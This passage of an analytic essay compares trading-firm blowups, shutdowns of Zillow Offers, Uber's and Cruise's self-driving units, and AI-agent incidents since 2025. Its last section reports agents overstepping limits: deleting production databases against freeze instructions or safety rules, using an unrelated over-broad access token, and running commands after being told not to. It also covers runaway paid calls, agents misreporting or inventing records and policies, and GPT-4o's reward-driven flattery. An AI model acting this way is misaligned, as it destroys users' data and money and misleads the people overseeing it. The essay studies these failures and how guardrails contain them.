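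That decision probably ruined HanMag. Without Cassia's share, the loss would have been about 10 billion won, half of HanMag's equity, and investors might have covered it. Instead, a rescuer would have had to put in 26 billion won just to bring the firm's equity back to zero. HanMag lost its license and went bankrupt in February 2015. The exchange won its claim for 41.1 billion won, but BizHankook's *46 Billion Won Loss in 143 Seconds* reports that it recovered only 3.4 billion, and HanMag's ordinary creditors received nothing.

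The bankruptcy trustee sued Cassia and lost in South Korea's Supreme Court in 2023. The trustee had argued that Cassia set out to exploit mistakes by placing about a hundred orders at prices where nobody would normally trade. The courts did not accept that Cassia had knowingly taken advantage, noting that it had entered many of its orders before the market opened and had traded the same way before and after that day. For the question of selection, Cassia's motive matters less than where the money went. Korea Herald's *U.S. hedge fund under probe for alleged illegal options trading* describes Cassia as trading by algorithm too, so the blowup ruined the owner of one automated trading program and enriched the owner of another.

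HanMag's trading loss did not drive such programs from the market either. A month later, South Korea's financial regulator, the FSC, announced its *Plan to Improve Security of Derivatives Transactions* (2014), which estimates that algorithms accounted for about 40 percent of trading in these options and promises safeguards that would not curtail the trading. HanMag had only licensed its software, so the program may have stayed in use after the firm went bankrupt.

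On August 16, 2013, four months before HanMag's accident, a trader at Everbright Securities, a large Chinese broker, was using a system that buys baskets of shares when they are cheaper than a fund holding the same shares. One basket was missing some shares, so the trader used a function meant to buy them. Because of a programming error, the function ordered whole baskets instead, sending out 23.4 billion yuan of purchase orders in a few seconds. A check against the account's credit limit should have blocked them, but the system recorded their price as zero, so no quantity could exceed the limit. Orders worth about 7.3 billion yuan were filled.

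Everbright lost about 194 million yuan that day, a small amount relative to its equity of more than 20 billion. The Chinese regulator imposed a record penalty of 523 million yuan (Financial Times, *South Korea exchange rushes to implement 'kill switch'*) because Everbright had sold index futures and fund shares that afternoon before telling the market about its mistake. The regulator also restricted the firm's trading on its own account, but Everbright stayed in business.

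On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered that figure in the quantity field, which created an order worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell gradually over the day, which had sold $1.4 billion by the time the trader canceled the order. European share prices dropped sharply and then recovered. Citigroup lost $48 million, and British regulators fined it £61.6 million in 2024.

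Citigroup's algorithm was a bounded design that worked correctly. It would have stopped at its target, but the target was thousands of times too high. The bank avoided a much larger loss because a guardrail blocked more than half of the order and the algorithm traded slowly enough for a person to step in. Knight's algorithm had the right target but failed to count the shares it had already traded.

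The table lists the four firms by the size of the loss relative to capital. The percentages leave out fines.

| Firm | Loss | Equity before the loss | Cause | Who paid | What became of the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HanMag, 2013 | 46.2 billion won | About 20 billion won (loss: 230%) | Wrong number in a pricing formula, no price limits | Its owners, then other brokers through a shared fund | Bankrupt in 2015 |
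| Knight, 2012 | Over $460 million | $1.5 billion (loss: 31%) | Router with no working share counter | Its shareholders, who gave up most of the company to rescuers | Rescued within days, merged in 2013, sold in 2017 |
| Everbright, 2013 | 194 million yuan, plus a penalty of 523 million | Over 20 billion yuan (loss: under 1%) | Function that bought whole baskets, credit check that used a price of zero | Its shareholders | Survived, with limits on its own trading |
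| Citigroup, 2022 | $48 million, plus fines of £61.6 million | About $200 billion (loss: 0.02%) | Mistyped quantity | Its shareholders | Carried on |

### Survival followed capital more closely than aims

The firms' fates corresponded to the size of their losses relative to equity, the last figure in the third column. The firm that lost more than twice its equity went bankrupt, the one that lost nearly a third needed a rescue, and the two losses below 1 percent did not threaten either firm's survival.

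The programs' aims do not explain which firms were badly hurt. HanMag and Everbright were both trading for their own profit, but HanMag went bankrupt and Everbright survived. The programs at Knight and Citigroup were filling orders of a fixed size, yet Knight nearly failed while Citigroup was barely affected. If blowups had been eliminating the firms with more aggressive software, Knight should have been among the safer ones.

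One firm can absorb a loss that would ruin another. HanMag lost somewhat more than $40 million, less than Citigroup did. In the second quarter of 2012, shortly before its router failed, Knight lost $35.4 million on Facebook's stock-market debut, when problems at the Nasdaq exchange disrupted trading. That loss would have wiped out HanMag, but Knight still reported a $3.3 million profit for the quarter.

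Access to new money is harder to separate from the size of the loss, because a firm can refinance more easily if the loss leaves something worth buying. The two explanations therefore tend to apply to the same firms. Knight still had about a billion dollars of equity when its investors bought in, and several of them sent it orders or competed with it. HanMag had negative equity and handled little that other firms could not. Knight's case does show that capital alone was not enough, since the firm nearly failed for lack of cash and confidence despite its remaining equity.

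The rules about canceling trades mattered too. HanMag could reverse its trades only if the other side agreed. The Financial Times reports that HanMag applied to reverse just one of its 36,100 mistaken orders, and that the loss on that order was too small to qualify. If the exchange had been able to cancel the rest, as it can under rules introduced afterward, a program with the same aim and error might not have put HanMag out of business.

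All of this favors large, well-connected firms, whatever software they run. If small firms fail while large ones absorb their own losses, the designs that large firms prefer may become more common, whether those are aggressive or bounded.

### What four well-known accidents cannot settle

The outcomes for four firms can line up with the size of their losses by chance. If the size of the loss had no effect on what happened next, one failure, one rescue and two survivals would still fall in this order one time in twelve. The link between capital and survival is believable mainly because the mechanism is obvious, and these cases illustrate that link more than they test it.

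Knight Capital and similar trading failures don't show how often bounded and open-ended designs fail. Suppose 1,000 firms run order routers with a stopping check and 20 run open-ended trading programs, and one firm in each group has a disaster over ten years. Newspapers would report one disaster of each kind, even though the open-ended programs failed at fifty times the rate. Finding the real rates would require counting the systems that never caused trouble, but firms rarely publish what software they run or what it is designed to do.

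The public also rarely learns of smaller accidents. Knight's $7.5 million mistake with test data appears in the SEC's findings because a far larger loss ten months later led to an investigation. A firm whose bounded programs caused repeated small losses, or whose guardrails stopped a disaster after the first $1,000 in losses, would probably never appear in a list like this one.

Firms with more capital also tend to have stronger controls. Citigroup's loss was a tiny fraction of its equity partly because the bank is enormous and partly because its controls blocked $255 billion of the order. HanMag had little capital and no price limits. With only four cases, it is impossible to tell how much of Citigroup's safety came from its size and how much from its controls. A small firm with excellent controls would be more informative than any of the four.

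Whether Knight Capital Group counts as a failure or a survivor depends on whether one counts companies or businesses. The loss ended Knight as a company within eleven months, but its brokerage kept operating as a KCG subsidiary, and the kind of trading it did continued under new owners. The defective code was eliminated much sooner, as Knight removed it from its servers within days of the accident.

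## Automated products shut down after losses

Some companies have closed a whole automated product, whereas Knight Capital kept trading after its accident. These closures are a stronger test of whether losses eliminate designs. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, Zillow stopped buying homes in 2021, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024. All three owners were still solvent, so they gave up these products by choice. Other companies now do the same work, and the largest of them have been expanding quickly.

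### Zillow's overpriced homes

Zillow runs the most visited property website in the United States. In 2018 it started Zillow Offers, which bought homes, renovated them and resold them. This required forecasting prices six months or more ahead, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*.

In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). Revenue from its home business had grown more than sixfold in a year, and the company could not renovate and resell homes fast enough. It had also paid too much for them, and it reduced the value of its unsold homes by $304 million, or about $31,000 for each home it had bought that quarter (Zillow, 2021). It was trying to sell about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for $2.8 billion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). That is about $400,000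 a home, so Zillow had overpaid by roughly 8 percent.

A home buyer can overpay even if its forecasts are right on average. Suppose every home will resell for $400,000, but half of the buyer's forecasts are $30,000 too high and half are $30,000 too low. Owners who know the local market will accept the high offers and reject the low ones, so the buyer ends up mostly with homes it overvalued. Economists call this adverse selection. A cap on purchases would reduce the loss, though it would not correct the prices. At $31,000 a home, overpaying for 500 homes costs about $16 million. Zillow lost so much because it made the same mistake on thousands of homes. A bounded aim would probably have helped more here than in either of the self-driving cases.

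Stopping was also slow. Zillow announced a pause two weeks before it announced the closure, yet it still expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had not yet bought. It had already signed contracts for many of them, and shutting down the program could not cancel those contracts.

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said that home prices were far harder to forecast than the company had expected, and that expanding Zillow Offers further would make the company's earnings and balance sheet too volatile. He also said the service had served only a small portion of Zillow's customers. The company cut about a quarter of its workforce.

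Zillow could have absorbed the loss. It held $3.2 billion in cash and investments, and the write-down and expected fourth-quarter losces came to at most 18 percent of that. But the home business had lost $254 million before tax in the first nine months of 2020, and without the write-down it would still have lost about $118 million in the third quarter of 2021. It also needed a lot of capital. The homes Zillow bought that quarter cost about $3.9 billion at $400,000 each, more than all of its cash and investments. Zillow also had a profitable website and advertising business to return to, which earned $130 million before tax in the same quarter.

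### Two crashes involving self-driving cars

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a street at night. The car's sensors had detected her about six seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2018). The software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. With 1.3 seconds left, it determined that the car needed to brake hard, but Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking.

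That left the backup driver as the main safeguard. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board concluded the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. The board also criticized Uber's safety culture, and its chairman said the company "did not make safety the top priority."

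Uber had many smaller warnings before Herzberg's death. In the preceding 18 months, its test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Most were minor rear-end collisions. Arizona's authorities told investigators that they had collected no safety information from the companies testing there.

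Uber kept the unit for another 33 months. In December 2020, while the pandemic was depressing its main ride business, it sold the unit to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles. Uber presented the sale as a partnership and took a stake in Aurora.

Cruise's crash led to a much faster shutdown, at least at first. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco. A driverless Cruise car then hit the pedestrian too and tried to pull over, a maneuver meant to get it safely out of traffic, but it dragged the person along the road and made the injuries worse. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise then paused its service nationwide. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* counts the accident among the problems that slowed the service.

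GM executives kept saying for more than a year that the robotaxis would return (Mathews, 2024). GM had spent nearly $10 billion on Cruise since buying control of it in 2016, according to IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis*, and Cruise was still losing money. A robotaxi company in that position has a strong reason to expand, because it can recover its development costs only by running many cars.

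On December 10, 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work. GM (2024) cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service, and did not mention the crash. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year. It planned to move Cruise's engineers to driver assistance, including Super Cruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel while they watch the road. Super Cruise does less than a robotaxi and for now relies on the driver as a safeguard, but GM described this work as a step toward fully autonomous personal cars.

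None of this software had an unlimited goal. Knight's router had a bounded task, and so did the robotaxis that crashed, since a robotaxi drives to an address and stops. The companies had the open-ended aim of putting more cars in more places. If these crashes favored bounded aims, the effect should show up in how far the surviving companies want to expand.

### Opendoor after Zillow

Opendoor, which has bought and resold homes since 2014, outlasted Zillow Offers and became much more cautious for a while. In the third quarter of 2025 it bought a third as many homes as a year earlier. According to Barchart, management blamed the low volume and weak margins on the company's earlier risk-averse strategy. The new chief executive, Kaz Nejatian, promised to buy and sell more aggressively and to abandon what he called an "asset manager" mindset, as Meenan (2025) reports in *Opendoor Floats Plan to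 ‘Rebuild’ During Q3 Earnings Call*.

Opendoor's *Q3 2025 Open House* (2025) lists "Scale Acquisitions" as the first of three management objectives. The company also began publishing its goals for purchase contracts. These goals are target quantities, like the warehouse's 500 units, but Opendoor presents larger volumes as progress, and there is no sign that it would stop buying once it reached a target.

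| | Zillow, third quarter 2021 | Opendoor, third quarter 2025 | Opendoor, third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes bought | 9,680 | 1,169 | 4,865 |
| Homes sold | 3,032 | 2,568 | 2,728 |
| Write-down on unsold homes | $304 million | $14 million | $53 million |
| Loss for the quarter | $422 million (home business only, before tax) | $90 million | $218 million |

Opendoor tried to limit its risk. Its *Q2 2026 Open House* (2026) describes faster resales and a program called Cash Now, More Later, which puts less of the company's capital at risk in each home. In June 2026, 9 percent of its listed homes had been on the market for more than 120 days, compared with 27 percent in the market as a whole. Most of its borrowing was secured by the homes, under terms that generally kept those lenders from claiming its other assets.

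Unsold homes accumulated despite these limits. By the end of September 2026, the share listed for more than 120 days had doubled to 18 percent, and Opendoor held $2.57 billion of homes, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Opendoor Q3 2026* (2026). Its purchases and sales imply a stock of about 7,600 homes, more than Zillow had offered to sell to investors just before it closed Zillow Offers. But Opendoor's write-down was only about 2 percent of the homes' value. It may have priced its purchases better than Zillow did, or it may not yet have recognized all of its losses. Opendoor planned to focus on selling homes in the next quarter.

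Johansen (2026) reports in *What Offerpad Solutions (OPAD) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* that Offerpad, a smaller rival of Opendoor, cut its purchases when mortgage rates rose late in the quarter. But Opendoor bought 11 percent more homes than in the previous quarter. Offerpad was probably the safer buyer that quarter, but it was responding to higher rates and could expand again when they fall.

Automated home buying may still be smaller than it was. Opendoor bought half as many homes in the third quarter of 2026 as Zillow did in its last full quarter. Zillow's exit and a weak housing market could both have contributed, and nothing in Opendoor's plans suggests that the business will stay small.

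### Waymo and Tesla after Cruise

Alphabet's Waymo is the clear leader among American robotaxi services. By September 2026 it was open to the public in 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It starts small in each new city. Bloomberg estimated that Waymo had more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco but only dozens in Denver and San Antonio (cited in Herger 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). Waymo was also admitting new riders gradually in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, although tens of thousands had signed up.

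These limits work like the warehouse's card limit, and when Waymo relaxes them, it expands. In late October 2026 it was adding nearly 250 square miles of service in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). It reportedly planned to grow from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), and had just borrowed $5 billion for expansion. Neither the service areas nor the fleet plan suggests a size at which Waymo would stop expanding.

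Waymo is also growing before it has made full use of its existing cars. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that state data show a record 1.53 million Waymo rides in California in September 2026, but that the cars drove nearly half of their miles there without a passenger.

Tesla entered the market six months after GM left it. It began in June 2025 with 10 to 12 supervised cars and had more than 1,300 by December 2026, according to Kothari in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Tesla reached 10 million autonomous miles in about a year and a half, compared with ten years for Waymo, though Tesla's total may include supervised driving. Lambert (2026) notes in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles a week as Tesla nationally in October.

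Tesla also limits its robotaxis. They stay within mapped service areas, and those in the San Francisco Bay Area have human supervisors because California requires them, Kothari writes in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. The move to unsupervised driving in Austin was slow. In August 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) described it only as likely. But most of Tesla's robotaxis are in Texas and Florida, which impose fewer restrictions, so the company has grown fastest where outside limits are weakest. Tesla still has ambitious plans after Cruise's closure. The pay package of its chief executive, Elon Musk, includes a target of one million robotaxis, more than 700 times the current fleet, and Musk has spoken of two million.

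Waymo's slow start may have helped it avoid a disaster like Uber's or Cruise's. If so, the lesson is about how fast to expand and how well the cars drive rather than about ambition, since Waymo's ambitions are at least as large as Cruise's were. Alphabet was also willing to fund Waymo through many unprofitable years, much like the patient owners in Blume and Easley's model, and kept supporting it after GM gave up on Cruise.

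### How much the losses explain

The size of a loss does not predict closure well. Zillow closed its home-buying business after it lost $539 million before tax in the first nine months of 2021. Opendoor had accumulated losses of $3.9 billion by September 2025 but kept operating, after raising about $314 million that year by selling shares and convertible notes. Zillow could go back to a profitable website, while Opendoor would have had little left without home buying. Uber and GM, which also quit, had larger businesses to protect. Alphabet and Tesla have other businesses too but have continued, so having another business makes quitting easier but not inevitable.

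Overpaying for homes probably explains most of Zillow's decision to close Zillow Offers and nearly all of the timing, since the company announced the write-down and the closure on the same day. Earlier losses and the need for capital made the business harder to defend. If Zillow Offers had been profitable before 2021, Zillow, which had $3.2 billion in cash and investments, might well have kept it and bought fewer homes.

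The crash and Cruise's dealings with regulators explain why its cars stopped running in 2023. They explain less of GM's decision to stop funding Cruise 14 months later, because GM had meanwhile kept funding the company and promised its return. Cruise cost more than $1 billion a year and might have lost its funding even without the crash. The crash still made that more likely, because Waymo could expand while Cruise earned nothing from rides. California's permit suspension applied only to Cruise and left other driverless services free to operate, so it put no general pressure on companies to adopt smaller aims.

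The crash that killed Herzberg may have had little to do with Uber's later sale of its self-driving unit. Uber kept the unit for almost three years after the crash and sold it during a severe downturn in its main business. The unit's engineers and technology went to a company that was still trying to build self-driving vehicles, so even if the crash contributed to the sale, it did not eliminate the design.

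## Losses caused by AI agents since 2025

Zillow, Uber and GM each gave up a whole product. Companies that lose data or money through language-model agents, programs that use a language model to do tasks such as fixing code or reconciling accounts, seem to react differently. In the best-documented cases since 2025, they or their suppliers restricted what the agents could access and kept using them or selling services for them. Each of these agents had a specific job, so its aim was already limited, but its owner had put few limits on how it could do that job.

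### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Although he had told it to freeze all changes, the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Cohesity, a data-security company, recounts that the agent also made up 4,000 user records. The agent told Lemkin that the deletion could not be undone, but the restore function worked when he tried it.

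The freeze was only an instruction, and Lemkin complained on X that Replit gave him no way to enforce it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He promised Lemkin a refund and said Replit had begun automatically separating development databases from production ones. Replit was also working on a mode in which the agent could discuss a plan without changing the code. Both measures are guardrails, and an agent that cannot reach the production database may still try to finish its task by deleting whatever it can reach.

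Nine months later, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that provides car-rental firms with software for reservations, payments and vehicle records. Its founder describes the accident in a post on X (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). On April 24, 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate setup for testing. When a login credential did not match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume.

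The agent deleted the volume using an access token from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, without realizing that it also permitted deletions throughout the company's account at Railway, its cloud provider. The volume turned out to hold both the production database and its backups. Railway's API required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, and Crane believes it broke them. The rule the agent quoted afterward forbids destructive Git commands, which alter the history of a program's code, unless the user asks for them. Read literally, the rule does not cover a cloud storage volume, although its purpose is clear. The agent's "confession" is weak evidence of why it acted, because the model wrote it after the deletion, in reply to a question from Crane. Crane concluded that written rules are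 only advice to a model, and that enforcement has to come from the systems the model connects to.

The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old, so when people arrived on Saturday morning to collect their cars, the rental firms that used PocketOS had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

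Railway then recovered the data. Abdelwahab says in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the accident, that the company keeps off-site disaster-recovery copies whether or not a customer sets up backups. Without them, PocketOS might have had to continue with a three-month gap in its records, which could have ruined a small company whose customers depend on it every day. The copies helped PocketOS roughly as the new investors' money had helped Knight, but PocketOS didn't have to give up shares.

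Crane complained that Railway did not let customers restrict what a token could do. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but that the steps for creating a token made the broadest one the easiest to choose. Railway promised to review those steps. It also made deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours, as they already were on its website, and delayed the deletion of backups.

These changes protect every Railway customer. A supplier can spread a guardrail this way in a few days, without any customer failing or changing its own agent. Railway still encourages the use of agents, and Abdelwahab recommends in the post both Railway's own agent and its service for connecting other companies' agents.

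Cursor and Anthropic were in a better position to change how the agent behaved. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) notes that neither had publicly addressed its part in the deletion by the time Railway recovered the data. Anthropic already knew of the general problem. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a safety report published with the model in February 2026, it reported that the model sometimes took risky actions without permission when coding, and in one case used an access token it had come across. Developers revise their training with each new model, often without linking a revision to a particular accident, so Anthropic may have made changes without announcing them.

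### Runaway bills

Money that an agent spends on computing is lost unless the supplier waives the bill. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google Cloud's security business Mandiant, is the original source for one such loss, at an unnamed global financial-services company. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives the details. The company used an agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger, with permission to read and change its billing databases. When the agent's formatting tool failed on a record with a corrupted blank value, the agent kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 paid calls to other services in under an hour. The calls cost about $50,000, and the agent also disrupted live transactions.

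The agent was supposed to stop once the ledger was right, but that record made this impossible, so a limited aim became open-ended. Shinriki and colleagues' satisficing rule similarly never settles on an option when all of them fall short of the target. Repeated attempts can also do more damage. An engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse with further actions based on it.

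At about $3.30 a call, a limit of 200 calls would have kept the cost under $700. Churchill recommends such a limit, which the system checks before each paid action, and a rule that the agent must stop and alert a person when a tool fails. The call limit is a guardrail. The rule about failed tools is also a guardrail if separate software halts the agent, since the agent's aim stays the same. But if the developer trains the agent to treat "I could not fix this record" as an acceptable result, the rule changes the aim by adding a second stopping point.

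Fifty thousand dollars is also little money for a global financial company, so the loss is hardly a blowup. A much smaller bill came closer to being one for a hobbyist. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, reports that in May 2026 an agent was assigned to scan a network that enthusiasts run for practice. A server rented for $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. The agent rented five large machines with a total of 240 virtual processors from Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and ran up a $6,531 bill in a day. The operator had set no spending limit and required no approval.

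AWS cut the bill by 71 percent, to $1,894, and the operator asked other enthusiasts for donations to pay the rest. Amazon absorbed the reduction, though running the machines presumably cost it less than the price it charged. This small-scale refinancing let the operator escape most of the cost of an agent with no spending limit.

Budget alerts would have been a poor substitute for a ceiling in either case. AWS records a machine rental within minutes, but the cost takes about a day to reach the billing data (InfoQ, 2026). An owner who watches the spending total may therefore learn about a runaway agent only after the bill is complete. The accounting agent, for example, finished its 15,000 calls in less than an hour. Watching for new machines can catch an agent while it is still working.

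### Guardrails and changes to the aim

The table sorts the announced responses. For the accounting agent, it lists the repair Churchill recommends, because the company is anonymous and its own repairs are not public.

| Case | Task | Missing limit | Who bore the loss | Guardrails | Change to aim or training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Build an application | No enforced freeze, no separation from live data | Lemkin in lost time, Replit through a refund | Separate databases, planning mode | None announced |
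| PocketOS, April 2026 | Routine work in a test setup | Over-broad token, no confirmation | PocketOS and its customers in disruption, Railway in recovery work | Delayed deletion, review of token choices | None announced |
| Accounting agent, reported September 2026 | Correct a ledger | No ceiling on calls or spending | The financial company | Call limit (recommended) | Stopping when a tool fails (recommended) |
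| Network scan, May 2026 | Scan a hobby network | No ceiling or approval | Operator, donors and AWS | None reported | None reported |

Large companies add controls around their agents too. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) describes an internal AWS agent that deleted and recreated part of a production environment while troubleshooting, causing an outage of about 13 hours. Amazon disputed press accounts that blamed the agent, saying that an employee's access permissions had been too broad. It began requiring a second person to review access to production systems.

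Who suffers the loss helps explain this pattern. PocketOS rented its agent from Cursor, which used Anthropic's model Claude. PocketOS could withdraw a token in minutes, and Railway could rewrite its deletion command in days, but neither could retrain Claude. A company can reword its agent's task, as the warehouse owner does by asking for 500 units, but Lemkin and Crane had both relied on wording, and it had not worked. Experiences like theirs give owners a reason to trust written aims less and external limits more.

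External limits also fail. Crane's post cites a bug in Cursor's Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep an agent from changing anything until the user approves. A member of Cursor's team acknowledged the bug in December 2025. One user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. Because Cursor supplies the mode to all its users, a bug in it can remove this protection from many companies at once.

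Halamish and Tokarev, who work at the data-security software company Cyera, think agents cause damage because they pursue their tasks with no sense of what else the company using them cares about. They expect guardrails to stop the crudest failures, such as deletions without confirmation, but not to remove this cause. They predict that as agents improve, hidden errors in data will replace obvious deletions, and that an approval step is less likely to catch these errors. If they are right, owners will eventually have a stronger reason to want agents with a different aim. The prediction is plausible, but it rests more on reasoning than on their incident counts, in which deletion is still the largest category of damage.

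The different aim need not be bounded in the sense of having a smaller target. The PocketOS agent and the accounting agent already had small targets, but they needed a reason to leave other things alone and to give up when they could not do the task safely. An agent told to get 500 units needs the same. Otherwise, if the usual supplier has only 300, it might empty another warehouse to make up the difference. Alexis (2026) makes a related point in *Why AI agents go rogue*, that the risk grows when permitted actions are unclear or when a system has no safe way to stop at an obstacle.

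### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The withdrawal shows what a change to training looks like. The case involved a chatbot's tone, not an agent that deleted or spent something, but OpenAI explained in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (both 2025), how the training had gone wrong.

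During training, a scoring system rates a model's answers, and the training process adjusts the model to earn higher ratings, known as the *reward signal*. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that the new signal, together with other changes that had each looked useful, had weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. The updated model praised poor ideas, and OpenAI found that it also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

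Before OpenAI released the update on April 25, some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. Complaints followed within two days. OpenAI first changed the model's written instructions, which was quick but only partly fixed the problem. On April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

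The company then said it would revise its training methods to steer models away from flattery, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, test for flattery before each release, and hold back a model for behavior problems even when its scores were good. The first two commitments change what training rewards. The other two are checks on the company's own process.

This is the clearest case here of a developer removing a type of design, since OpenAI withdrew that version of GPT-4o from every ChatGPT user at once. But OpenAI still trained its models to score as high as possible, on a signal it hoped would better match what users need, so the replacement was not a bounded design either.

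The circumstances also made a quick reversal unusually easy. OpenAI owned the model and the product, had a working earlier version ready, and served about 500 million people a week, so many public examples of the fault appeared. OpenAI learned from complaints and the risk to its reputation, without a bankruptcy or large measured loss forcing the decision. A rare deletion produces much less evidence. If an agent wrongly deletes something in one task out of a million, its developer may have to search for the pattern before training against it, while a cloud company can add a confirmation step the same afternoon.

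### Whether customers left

Lemkin criticized Replit harshly but kept using it, and later wrote about other applications he had built with it. Crane contacted lawyers and urged Railway's customers to reconsider the company. According to Tom's Hardware, after Railway recovered the data, he wrote that he had always loved its service and wanted to work with it on better tools. He did not say in that message whether PocketOS kept using Cursor. In his first post, Crane mentioned no cancellations by the rental firms, but he wrote it about a day after the deletion, when few would have had time to switch.

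In April 2025, when Cursor users asked why the program kept logging them out, the company's automated support agent cited a nonexistent rule allowing one device per subscription. A person corrected the answer about three hours later, but by then the claim had spread and Cursor had lost subscriptions, according to Cohesity. Cursor started labeling AI-written support emails, which warns customers but does not change the agent.

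Those departures are not visible in the revenue of Anysphere, which makes Cursor. The company announced in November 2025 that its annualized revenue had passed $1 billion, up from $500 million in June. Replit reported in September 2025, two months after the deletion of Lemkin's database, that its annualized revenue had grown from $2.8 million to $150 million in less than a year. Anthropic put its annualized revenue at $14 billion in February 2026. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 500 million at the time of the flattering update to more than 900 million in February 2026.

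Growth this fast can hide lost business. A company that loses a tenth of its customers after an accident but triples its sales to everyone else still appears unharmed. The figures for Anthropic and ChatGPT predate the PocketOS deletion, so they show the size of the business, not the effect of that accident. Given that size, losses like these are unlikely to threaten a large developer, especially since most of them fall on customers. A lasting change in the rules on who pays could alter that. For instance, Brinsa (2026) reports in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the head of the US Federal Trade Commission objects to treating agents as independent of the companies behind them.

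### What surveys and incident lists can count

The well-known cases may be unusual, but survey evidence suggests that less dramatic trouble with agents is common, especially in Britain. For a 2026 poll, Harris Poll questioned 685 chief information officers, the executives responsible for a company's technology, in the UK, France, Germany, the US, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (The News International, 2026) reports that 53 percent of the British officers said they had seen an AI agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers, compared with an average of 31 percent across all the countries.

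Dataiku, the sponsor, sells software for building and supervising AI systems, so it benefits if companies worry about their agents. If respondents were split equally among the eight countries, about 86 were British, and random sampling alone could put the British figure between about 42 and 64 percent. Britain would probably still be above the average, but officers there may also supervise their agents more closely or be more willing to admit problems. Breaking company policy can mean anything from sending a rude email to deleting a database, and the percentages don't measure how much money anyone lost.

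Other surveys from autumn 2026 produced very different numbers because they asked about different things.

| Survey | Who reported trouble | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| Harris Poll for Dataiku | 53% of chief information officers in the UK, 31% overall | An agent breaking policy, with an effect on the business or customers |
| ServiceNow | 88% of UK firms | An "agentic security incident" in the past year |
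| EMA | 65% of enterprises | An agent acting beyond its intended scope |
| BSI | 75% of businesses | Any AI failure in the past year |
| Gravitee | Half of firms | A security incident involving an agent |

*88% of UK firms have had an "agentic security incident" in the last year* (Kelly, 2026) reports the ServiceNow figure, and *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports the figure from the research firm EMA. The BSI and Gravitee results come from *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (Mills, 2026) and *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (DIGIT, 2026). ServiceNow and Gravitee sell products for managing agents, and BSI sells certification. Fewer than half of the businesses in BSI's study had a formal process for managing AI incidents (Mills, 2026), so many of the answers probably came from memory instead of records.

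Surveys also reach only companies that still exist, so they would miss any firm that an agent had ruined. Even so, if half of British companies have had such an incident and reports of bankruptcies caused by agents are this scarce, most of the incidents must have been small enough for the company to survive.

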